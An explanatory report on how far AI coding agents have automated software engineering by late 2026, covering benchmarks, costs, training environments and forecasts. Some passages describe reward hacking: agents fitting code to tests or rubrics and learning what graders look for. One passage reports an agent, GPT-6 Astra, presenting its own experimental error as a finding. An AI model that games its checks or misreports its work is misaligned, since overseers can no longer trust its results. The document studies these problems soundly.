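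The bias can also hide progress, because people hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A company could estimate the bias by drawing tasks at random from its engineers' lists and giving them all to agents, including those the engineers expect agents to fail.

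OpenAI's September figures also leave out tasks for which the AI classifier judging the outcomes could not determine success or failure. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The omitted tasks are unlikely to be typical, because outcomes are hardest to determine when a task calls for judgment or its effects appear later, and agents seem to be weaker at such work.

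OpenAI also reports agent workdays per human workday, which measures how long agents run. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread August's figure of 3.1 as more than three days of research output. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed were still complaining about agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

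### Whole projects for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. People then compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large improvement for thirteen months, and it is harder to attribute to choosing easy tasks because the agents don't pick the projects.

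Software makes up a small part of the index, mainly games and interactive web pages. Most projects are design and media work, such as video, 3D models, architectural drawings and audio. A model could therefore raise its score a lot by getting better at animation without getting any better at maintaining a payment system.

The index also leaves out several stages of the development stack. The brief is already written, the collection excludes work that requires talking to the client, and the job ends at delivery. The gym's app would be judged on the day the owner first sees it, before any member has paid through it. A score of 41.3% is good evidence that agents can often turn a complete brief into professional work, but it doesn't measure how often the gym's owner could go a year without an engineer.

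### What the agents cost

EconoTimes reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, the figure rose from $7,000 to $23,000. The median for October comes to about $550,000 a year over 230 working days, and is well above the $1,000 a day per engineer that StrongDM treats as a minimum.

These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the company presumably pays less to run its own models. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI sets no limit on its employees' use and that extra use costs little. The increase since August may reflect more work, a switch to more expensive models or changes in how the models and their harnesses behave. High spending therefore doesn't prove that each additional dollar was worthwhile.

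Researchers seem to value the agents. A survey asked 101 people at OpenAI a hypothetical question about how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%.

Failures add to the cost of each finished task. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and retries are independent, a finished task takes 2.2 attempts on average (1/0.46), and someone has to check every attempt. For a small business, the checking would often cost more than the model. The gym might pay a few dollars for an agent to write the pause button and several hundred for a programmer to spend half a day checking it. Automatic checks can lower that bill, but only as far as the owner can safely rely on them.

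### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Suppose the pause button used to take ten working days, one for the owner's decisions and nine for work that agents can now do ten times faster. The nine days shrink to 0.9, but the owner still needs a day, so the project now takes 1.9 days, which is only about 5.3 times faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope:

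S = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/k)

S is the overall speed-up, P is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. With P = 0.9 and k = 10, S is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. Even if agents did their part instantly, S could not exceed 10.

The owner's decisions took 10% of the time before and now take 53%. Making the agents ten times faster again (k = 100) would raise the speed-up to about 9.2. Keeping the agents at their current speed and giving them nine-tenths of the owner's work (P = 0.99) would have exactly the same effect. OpenAI expects that in its own research, too, the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

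Johnston and colleagues cite research suggesting that large gains on individual tasks already carry over only imperfectly to final output, because people still have to do work further down the line. Other research they cite found the largest gains where AI can carry out several consecutive steps. If a person has to approve each of ten steps, the work stops ten times, even if each approval takes a minute. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of model improvement on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times its historical rate. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast is what one would expect from Amdahl's law.

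Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but agents can change it for better or worse. They can add to the human share by producing more proposals than anyone can read. They can also work on family memberships while the owner is deciding about the pause button. The gym would then get more features per month, but no single feature would arrive sooner. If each feature needs a day of the owner's attention, the owner can't handle more than one a day.

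Feedback from users is slower still. Suppose that after building the pause button, the gym has to wait 30 days to see one full billing cycle before it can settle the rules. The project would then take 31.9 days instead of 40, so agents that work ten times faster would make the whole project only 1.25 times faster. Agents could shorten some of that wait by using a simulated clock and a good replica of the payment service to run a year of billing in minutes, though someone would still have to guess how real members will behave.

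## How agents could learn the work that is hard to grade

An engineer who has launched subscriptions for several businesses can guess fairly well how the gym's members will use a pause button, because she has seen what customers did at those businesses. Agents get little practice of this kind. They learn mainly from text and from exercises that a computer can grade soon after the agent finishes, but nobody can grade a guess about how members will use the button in August until then.

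### The case for better practice

Erdil and colleagues, who count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies need nobody with expertise in it, argue that better training data could teach agents the whole job. Their company, Mechanize, makes training exercises for AI laboratories, so it stands to gain if the laboratories agree. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents lack abilities mainly because they lack the right data. Erdil and colleagues concede that models learn much less efficiently than human brains. But they think large amounts of data and computing power can make up for this, as they did with language. Training GPT-4 on the text available in 1980 would have failed however much computing power anyone used, and they think software engineering was in a similar position in 2025.
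2. Imitation followed by practice can supply the data. A model first learns from records of professionals at work, then improves by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Neither method alone would have produced the leading models of 2025.
3. Varied practice will produce general skill. Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to be good at the tasks they practised and poor at unfamiliar ones. Erdil and colleagues blame the narrowness of the exercises and expect richer ones to fix it, as more varied text did for language models.
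4. Models with enough general skill will learn on the job from their own successes and failures, without specially built exercises.

The example of 1980 shows that too little data can hold back a good method, but it doesn't show that a lack of data is holding agents back now. The third step matters most, because nobody can build exercises for every situation. The evidence for it is mixed. Trinh and colleagues' small model, trained to ask better questions about database queries, also got better at asking about software changes. However, *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which extra training on descriptions paired with code made models better at writing code but not at understanding what code does when it runs. Neither result settles the matter, because the first involved the same skill in two settings and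 the second used imitation, which is only the first half of what Erdil and colleagues propose.

### Inside a training environment

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic grader. Mechanize compares each task to a take-home assessment for a job applicant. An exercise based on the gym might work like this:

1. **Task.** The environment starts a fresh copy of the gym's software and asks the agent to let members pause and get a refund for the unused days.
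2. **Actions.** The agent reads the code, edits it and runs the app. It may also be able to send questions to a model playing the owner.
3. **Grade.** When the agent stops, the grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. It gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
4. **Update.** The agent attempts the task several times from the same starting point. The training program then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to do what it did in the better attempts.

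One common method gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the average:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward over the attempts. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes each get an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures each get −0.25, so training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

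If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Erdil and colleagues therefore want the model to learn by imitation first, so that at least some attempts succeed. So that some attempts also fail, Mechanize builds tasks around things that leading models still get wrong, and advises new engineers to make their first idea for a task ten times harder.

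In the simplest version, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt pasted the refund code into five files, training reinforces the pasting along with everything else. Gu and colleagues warn that rewards based on tests can have this effect, because correct but badly written code still scores highly.

A Mechanize engineer takes about a week to make one task and spends most of that time testing and correcting the grader. One faulty grader checked the agent's code for a particular name that the agent had no way of knowing. Another gave zero to an agent that had put its finished work in a separate copy of the repository, even though the instructions had not made clear which copy to use. A model trained on many tasks with faults like these would learn to guess what graders look for.

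The company has about 35 staff, so even if all of them made tasks, they would finish fewer than 2,000 a year. Coding agents already do part of this work, but some of the need for software expertise has moved from the companies that use software to the companies that train agents. This shift saves labor, because a week of one engineer's time might improve a model that serves thousands of gyms.

### Grading what tests can't see

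Checking whether a change passes a thorough set of existing tests is easy. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to judge whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who can't say exactly what they want. Graders for such qualities have to rely on something other than the project's tests, and each can reward the wrong thing:

| What the gym needs | When a person could tell | Possible grader | How an agent could score well without it |
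|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | At once | Existing tests | Fit the code to the tests |
| Code that is easy to maintain | After a careful reading, or later | A model with a list of points to check | Satisfy the list and neglect everything else |
| A satisfied owner | After some weeks of use | A simulated owner with hidden wishes | Learn what simulated owners usually want |
| A design that lasts for years | After years of changes | Later changes that the agent doesn't know about | Prepare only for the changes that exercise-writers tend to think of |

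Mechanize combines tests with a rubric, which is a list of points that a language model checks in the finished work. Tests give consistent results, but they require very specific instructions. For example, a test that opens the pause page needs the page's address, so the task has to specify one. An agent trained only on such tasks gets a lot of practice at following exact instructions, but the gym's owner can't write instructions that exact. A model using a rubric can accept any reasonable address, but it may give the same work different marks on different days.

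Anyone who uses a rubric must also decide how to handle partial credit. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used rubrics to grade six models on the regular work of Epoch AI, including planning research and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric points on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

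Training a model on such scores would reward it fairly well for unacceptable work. Requiring every point would avoid this, but nearly all attempts would then score zero, leaving the model little to learn from. A reasonable compromise would be to make a few points compulsory, such as never charging a paused member, and give partial credit for the others. Someone would still have to know which points should be compulsory.

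Simulated users can grade how well an agent deals with people. Mechanize wants its tasks to expose, among other failures, agents that settle important design questions by themselves in ways their users would not have approved. The hidden requirements that Chen and colleagues gave their simulated user could also expose this failure. Trinh and colleagues have already used hidden facts as a source of reward, with some success. But a simulated owner has only the requirements its author thought of, and lacks those a real owner would discover through use, such as finding after two months that the refund rule annoys the front desk.

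An environment could grade how well a design lasts by giving the agent's code to another agent, requesting several unannounced features and counting how many work. This grader could fail too. On SlopCodeBench, which tests agents in a similar way, GPT-5.5's tidier code passed fewer tests, so rewarding passed tests would have favoured the messier code. If tidiness helps only after many more changes, the exercise would have to be longer and more expensive.

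Errors in a grader do more harm in training than in a benchmark. A grader that wrongly accepts one poor solution in 20 may be accurate enough to compare two models. But in training, the agent makes thousands of attempts, and a poor solution that the grader accepts gets the same reward as a good one. If such solutions are easier to produce than good ones, the agent will produce them more and more often.

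### Whether benchmark scores say much about autonomy

Max Trivedi argued in March 2026 that what is easy to benchmark is also easy to train, so benchmark scores are weak evidence of autonomy. A large benchmark needs an automatic grader, and a laboratory can use the same sort of grader to produce rewards. Scores will therefore rise fastest on work that can be graded automatically, and agents may lag far behind on the rest of the job without anyone measuring the gap.

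Much of the evidence fits the view that agents do better on work that is easy to grade. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing software engineering tasks that would take people months or years, provided the results are easy to check. For one class of these tasks, it tentatively puts the 50% time horizon at a month or more as of 1 March 2026. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined work like coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment.

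Agents have also improved recently at work that a program cannot grade. Scores have risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the finished work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

But a person can judge a chart in seconds and a video in minutes. The reply shows that agents are improving at work people can judge quickly, but not that they are improving at decisions whose quality takes months to emerge. Hardly anyone has measured the quality of such decisions, partly because it takes so long. A five-year test of the gym's database design would end long after the model that produced it was obsolete.

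The laboratories publish too little about their training to show where the gains in design work came from. If models improved through practice at coding, slower kinds of judgment may improve in the same way. If the laboratories trained them directly on design work with rubrics, each new kind of work may need its own graders.

Trivedi's objection and the argument by Erdil and colleagues both imply that agents will learn whatever someone can grade well. They differ on how much can be inferred about the rest of the job from scores on today's benchmarks. Whether agents learn the rest depends on whether anyone can build good graders for it.

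### The bottlenecks of March 2025

Gu and colleagues listed obstacles that go beyond missing exercises. Twenty months later, some have eased much more than others. In this table, the second column draws on results from earlier in the development stack:

| Bottleneck in March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most coding systems did not use developers' tools | Largely eased: agents run apps, control browsers and search logs |
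| Codebases were too large for a model to read | Partly eased: leading models can read about a million tokens and search for the rest |
| Benchmarks covered little except writing code | Partly eased: newer ones cover asking questions, repairing live systems and building whole projects |
| Models rarely asked about vague requests | Eased a little: early-2026 models asked about 24% to 36% of the missing facts |
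| Models designed poorly for the long term | Largely unsolved: code became more eroded in 77% of SlopCodeBench runs |
| Models struggled with rare languages, private libraries and new versions | Probably eased, because agents can look up documentation and try the code |

In the last row, Gu and colleagues cite a model that solved 83% of a set of simple problems in Python but only 27% in D, a much rarer language. They also found a model using a made-up name for a mathematical theorem. An agent with a search tool and a compiler can catch many such errors, but these tools don't make it good at designing a large program in an unfamiliar language.

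Better harnesses contributed to several of the gains, especially in using tools and finding the right code. So a lack of training data did not account for all the missing abilities, though models also had to learn to use what the harnesses gave them. Agents have made the least progress on asking questions and long-term design, which are also among the hardest skills to grade, as Trivedi would predict, and Erdil and colleagues would too. Gu and colleagues suggest better training environments as one remedy for poor long-term planning.

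More data might help agents meet some unstated requirements. When models were asked to make a piece of astronomy software read a new file format, they added reading but not writing. Experienced developers would have added both, because a program that can open a file normally has to be able to save it. An agent could learn this convention from past projects, but it could not learn from them that a gym's founding members keep their old price, because nobody outside the gym knows that.

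### AI that speeds up its own improvement

If agents help laboratories build better models, the remaining abilities could arrive sooner than the past pace suggests. The most detailed outside evidence on this comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data.

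METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. Its main measurement, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

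METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

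The estimate has serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Including models from all developers lowers the acceleration to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions.

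Two narrower METR studies suggest the same thing. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models on one task with an easily measured result, so it can't show how much either model speeds up research as a whole. The other study, from July, used Anthropic's code output to estimate that AI more than doubled what researchers could do. METR (2026) warned that this estimate would be too high if the extra code was wordy, barely useful or written mainly for fun.

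This evidence mostly concerns work that is easy to specify and measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that existing benchmarks focus on software engineering and largely neglect how researchers generate and choose between ideas. They also suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

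Faster research might still help with hard-to-grade work if agents could build the graders. Designing an evaluation is much like designing a training task, since both need a realistic problem and a fair way to score the answer. Agents can already do parts of this job at Mechanize, but none of the evaluations that models designed for METR were useful to its staff. Agents seem to be weakest at the part that would let them extend their own training to work that requires judgment.

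### Learning from use and keeping notes

Agents could also learn about the gym by working there. This is continual learning, the fourth step of Erdil and colleagues' argument. Gu and colleagues describe it as a long-standing challenge in AI. Models struggled to keep up even with new versions of public code libraries, where the changes are documented.

A single gym would also give an agent very little experience to learn from. It has 12 monthly billing runs a year, and if a clumsy refund rule drove away one in 100 of its 400 members, neither the owner nor the agent could tell those four from ordinary cancellations. Across a thousand such gyms, the same rule would drive away 4,000 members, and a company serving all of them could find the cause, especially if it tried different rules at different gyms. But it would have to learn from all the gyms' records together without revealing one gym's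 business to another.

Feedback from use can also teach the wrong lesson. A member who receives too large a refund may be delighted. If the agent learns from complaints and praise, it will come to favour making mistakes that benefit members, or sending the owner reassuring messages. Somebody has to decide which outcomes count as success, as the designer of a training environment does.

The agent could instead keep the same model and write down what it learns. Notes take effect immediately, and the owner can read them, correct them and easily delete bad ones. They work well for facts, such as the founding members' price, but less well for skills, because an agent that has written "ask about exceptions" still has to recognise when an exception might matter. A mistaken note, such as a wrong account of what caused an incident, can also do damage for a long time.

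A larger context window lets an agent read more of these notes at once, and training can improve how well it writes and uses them. But neither gives the agent information it never received. If the owner makes a promise to a member at the front desk and tells nobody else, the agent can't remember it or learn from it.

Continual learning would also make it harder to decide how much authority an agent should have. If the model changes every night, a long record of safe releases becomes weaker and weaker evidence about the current version. The gym could keep the model fixed between occasional updates, let the notes change freely, and rerun all its saved scenarios before each new model works on the billing. The agent would learn more slowly, but the owner would have some idea of what it could be trusted to do.

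## What practitioners expect and how their forecasts have fared

The gym's owner could commission software now or wait until agents can build and maintain it on their own. Forecasts of that wait range from a few months to five years or more. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it comes from people forecasting different degrees of automation.

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, asked Anthropic's chief executive how much the share of code written by AI really shows, since compilers write nearly all machine code. Amodei agreed that people kept misreading his forecasts, and listed five claims that he considers very different from one another:

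| Amodei's claim | Comparison with the four degrees |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the code | Short of the first |
| AI writes all the code | The first |
| AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish | Short of the third |
| AI does all of today's engineering tasks | Roughly the third |
| Demand for engineers falls by 90% | Short of the fourth |

None of the five is about whether anyone reads the code. Amodei expects engineers to find new, higher-level work even after AI can do all of today's tasks. He also expects the 90% fall in demand, but he gave no date for it.

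### What company leaders have forecast

Some leaders say the first degree has already arrived. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had not edited code by hand for more than two months and that "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic was AI-generated, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's own figure for May was lower, at more than 80% of merged code. The published measurement deserves more weight than Cherny's post on X, though the two may count different things.

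The most definite forecast about the second degree comes from *What I believe about the future of software development* by Thorsten Ball (2026), a co-founder of Amp Code, which makes coding agents. Ball wrote in September that code review is already dead. He expects that people will soon be unable to find faults in a model's code in a reasonable time, and will examine only how the parts of a system fit together. He thinks even tests of small pieces of code may disappear. His evidence is that models wrote a 900-line program for a small circuit board, and it compiled and ran perfectly the first time. But that is a short program, and on SpecBench agents' hidden failures grew with the amount of code.

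Amodei's forecasts for the third degree have varied. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. A month later, he told Patel that he expected end-to-end coding in one or two years. He was nearly certain of it within ten years, because a machine can check so much of the work. He also said that writing long memos about a company's vision is the company's job and not part of software engineering. On that definition, agents could do all the engineering while someone who understands software still decided what to build.

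Cherny went further in February, saying the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026 (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). Both men work for a company that sells coding agents.

Other leaders have made forecasts about AI research, which includes a lot of software engineering but also requires choosing which experiments are worth running. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target, so it reflects what OpenAI is trying to do as well as what it expects. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away, as Chan and colleagues note. Anthropic is less definite in writing than its chief executive is in interviews. In June, the company published a timeline of its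 own development that dated the stage at which agents could build and train models themselves "20XX?".

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a company would keep using for software engineering even if the alternative were to keep all its software engineers instead. A company could meet this definition without laying off any engineers, because it only has to value the AI more than it values them. The milestone therefore falls well short of the fourth degree.

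The group's latest forecast, from 10 November, concerns two later milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such an AI could do everything the gym needs from an engineer, so this second forecast does cover the fourth degree, at least in terms of ability.

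Their main reason for moving the dates is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, compared with about 1.2 times that pace without AI. They calculate that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

The group then tried several ways to turn this figure into a date. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, points to July or September 2027. Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up points to mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

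Several of these results depend on METR's estimate, so they agree less than they seem to. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives an effect of about 1.2 instead of 1.7.

The group's dates have also moved a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were saying in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The group deserves credit for publishing its revisions and their causes, but anyone planning around the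 November dates should expect them to move again.

Its members don't sell AI models, but they want governments and companies to pause or slow frontier development, and short timelines make their case more urgent.

### The sceptics' best case

Programmers have long joked that the last 10% of the code takes as long as the first 90%. The point that the last part is disproportionately hard also applies to automation. Suppose the gym asks for 200 changes a year and agents complete 98% of them without help. The owner still needs a programmer four times a year, for the jobs the agents couldn't complete, in code the programmer has never seen. Raising the rate to 99% would halve the number of calls, but the owner would depend just as much on having a programmer available.

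This is a strong argument against expecting the fourth degree soon, but a much weaker one for believing that engineers' jobs are safe. If each call takes a day, one programmer working 230 days a year could look after 57 such gyms. Employment would then depend on how many more gyms want their own software once it becomes cheap.

The same reasoning fits the May 2025 forecast by Erdil and colleagues that AI may start automating software engineering before most other office jobs but finish after them. They gave no date, and the automation of other office jobs has not gone far enough to test the predicted order. They sell training exercises for AI, but the forecast is only partly good advertising for that product, since it implies that the product will take a long time to automate software engineering fully.

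Jason Gorman, who runs the training company Codemanship, argued in SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (August 2026) that AI makes established engineering methods more important, including writing tests first, dividing programs into small modules and reviewing continuously. One reason is that small modules let a model work with less context. The experience of OpenAI's team and of Carlini supports this, but agents carried out many of OpenAI's checks themselves, so these methods may matter more even as fewer people apply them.

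Patel also told Amodei that if agents make engineers so much more productive, there should be a flood of new software, and he had not seen one. Amodei replied that the effects would come very fast but not instantly. The study of more than 700 firms, which wrote more code but shipped no more software, is consistent with Patel's observation.

Some sceptics have revised their views on the first degree of automation, in which developers no longer type code. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Simon Willison recalls that six months earlier he had thought a ban on typing code was crazy. By the time of the interview, about 95% of the code he produced was code he had not typed himself. He says the bottleneck has moved to testing.

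### What developers want

Developers may refuse to hand over work that agents could do. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft about which work they would and would not give to agents. The researchers emailed 8,000 people, got 1,193 responses and analysed 448. Most of the excluded responses had no real answers to the open questions.

Each developer chose two or three kinds of work. For each, they said where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, what they did not want it to handle, and why. Three language models sorted the 1,535 task-level responses by the most autonomy the developer would accept, and two researchers checked a sample.

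In 74% of the responses, the developer would at most let AI do the work subject to their approval. In another 10%, they would let AI decide and proceed unless a developer stepped in, and in 16% they accepted AI acting with little or no human involvement. So in about a quarter of the responses, developers would allow something like the second or third degree, at least for the task in question.

| Kind of work | Typical limit | Odds of accepting more autonomy, relative to development |
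|---|---|---|
| Testing, code review and security | AI acts, developer approves | 1.67 |
| Development | AI acts, developer approves | 1 |
| Infrastructure and operations | AI acts, developer approves | 0.79 (possibly chance) |
| Design and planning | AI only suggests | 0.42 |
| Mentoring, communication, learning and documentation | AI only suggests | 0.33 |

The survey measures what developers want, although some answers depended on what they thought possible. One developer would gladly let AI take over code review "if it's capable", with a person checking afterwards. Better models could change that answer, but they would not change the answer of another developer, who enjoys coding and didn't want to give it up. A third refused because they were accountable for the result, and that answer might change only if the company changed who is accountable for mistakes.

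Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy from it, while years spent building software made no clear difference. Using AI may lead people to trust it, or people who already trust it may use it more. Together, the factors in the main statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in answers. Adding lasting differences between individuals raised this to 49%, so two developers doing the same job can easily disagree.

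The respondents all work for one company that strongly favours AI, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Their managers also do not have to follow their preferences. Developers who use AI tools heavily are not necessarily willing to let them work autonomously. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day, but that figure would include a developer who approves every line.

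### Which work may go first

Many people expect agents to take over coding first and planning last. The survey is consistent with this, since developers are much less willing to hand over design and planning than code. Agents also seem to be more capable at coding than at planning. Amodei accepts that agents improve fastest on work that can be checked, but says he already sees substantial progress carrying over to work that can't. Patel thinks that if little progress carries over, engineering as a whole may remain hard to automate even after coding is automated. Agents' recent gains on freelance projects judged by people are some evidence for Amodei's view, though these projects don't involve planning a product over several years.

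Some practitioners also expect new companies to change before old ones. Amodei says young startups adopt products like Claude Code many months before large enterprises, which have to involve lawyers, set up access for thousands of people and change security settings. Ball expects the gap between small and large companies to widen. Patel thinks citing such delays is an excuse for what models can't do. He points out that companies hire people all the time, and argues that an agent should be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read the company's chat history in minutes.

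Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, suggest why large organisations might remain slower than small ones even with excellent agents. A company can buy more agents more easily than it can add people with the authority to accept the risk of a change. In one example, an online shop splits cancelled orders into those the customer cancelled and those that expired unpaid. Agents can update the code quickly, but somebody has to decide what happens when a payment arrives just after an order expires, and the people responsible for orders and for payments may both have to agree. At the gym in their other example, the owner can decide alone. Wang and Liu have not yet tested this theory.

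The most impressive projects so far, including OpenAI's million-line codebase and Carlini's compiler, started from empty repositories, which favours new companies. Anthropic's conversion of a large codebase from Python to Rust shows that agents can also do much with old code when engineers design the checks.

Low-risk software may also change before critical systems. Amazon Web Services has released a program that imitates its cloud services so that developers can test against a local copy. Willison (2026) reports that a large swarm of agents made 29,684 changes to it in the first three weeks, about 1,400 a day. A fault in this program might produce a misleading test result, but it would not by itself take down a customer's live service.

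The developers of SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers, are at the cautious end. They do not accept code written by agents, according to a notice that Willison (2026) quotes. They will look at a concise proposal as a demonstration, then rewrite the change themselves. Quality may not be their only reason, because they also ask for legal paperwork placing contributions in the public domain. High stakes have not kept agents from writing code at Anthropic, where Claude writes it for systems that customers depend on. The stakes seem to matter more to whether people read the code.

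As agents take over these tasks, many practitioners expect engineers to specify and supervise the work instead. Anthropic already gives more weight to judgment in hiring than it used to. Ball expects the separate roles of product manager, designer and engineer to disappear, and sees no future for engineers who only pass tickets to agents and report back. He thinks knowing what to build and how to get feedback on it will matter more than ever.

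Supervision may not last as a separate job, though. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that people who no longer do the work may lose the skill to evaluate it and end up approving whatever agents produce. The falling share of junior staff at Anthropic adds to that worry, because today's supervisors learned to evaluate code by writing it, and the companies have not shown how their successors will learn.

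### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known software forecast that proved too early is Amodei's from March 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify the conditions and the overall design, so he was clearly describing the first degree.

Seven months later, Amodei said the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that the company-wide share of merged code was then closer to 50%. Including throwaway scripts would bring it nearer to 90%. The forecast was further off across the industry, since even in 2026 Google reported that AI generated only half of its new code. *2025 in AI predictions* rates the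 forecast false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is the wrong measure.

Redwood Research expected it to take nine to fifteen months to reach 90%. In month fourteen, Anthropic reported more than 80%, so that estimate was much closer. The author's median forecast for fully automating research engineering at the leading AI company was the start of 2032, though he thought it could plausibly happen before 2029. He made that forecast before the November 2025 models came out and may well have changed it since.

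Benchmark forecasts, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

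| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | Too early |
| Todd, August 2025: 23% on a competitive programming benchmark | End of 2026 | Too late: 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison: an 80% time horizon of three hours | End of 2026 | Too late: reached in April |
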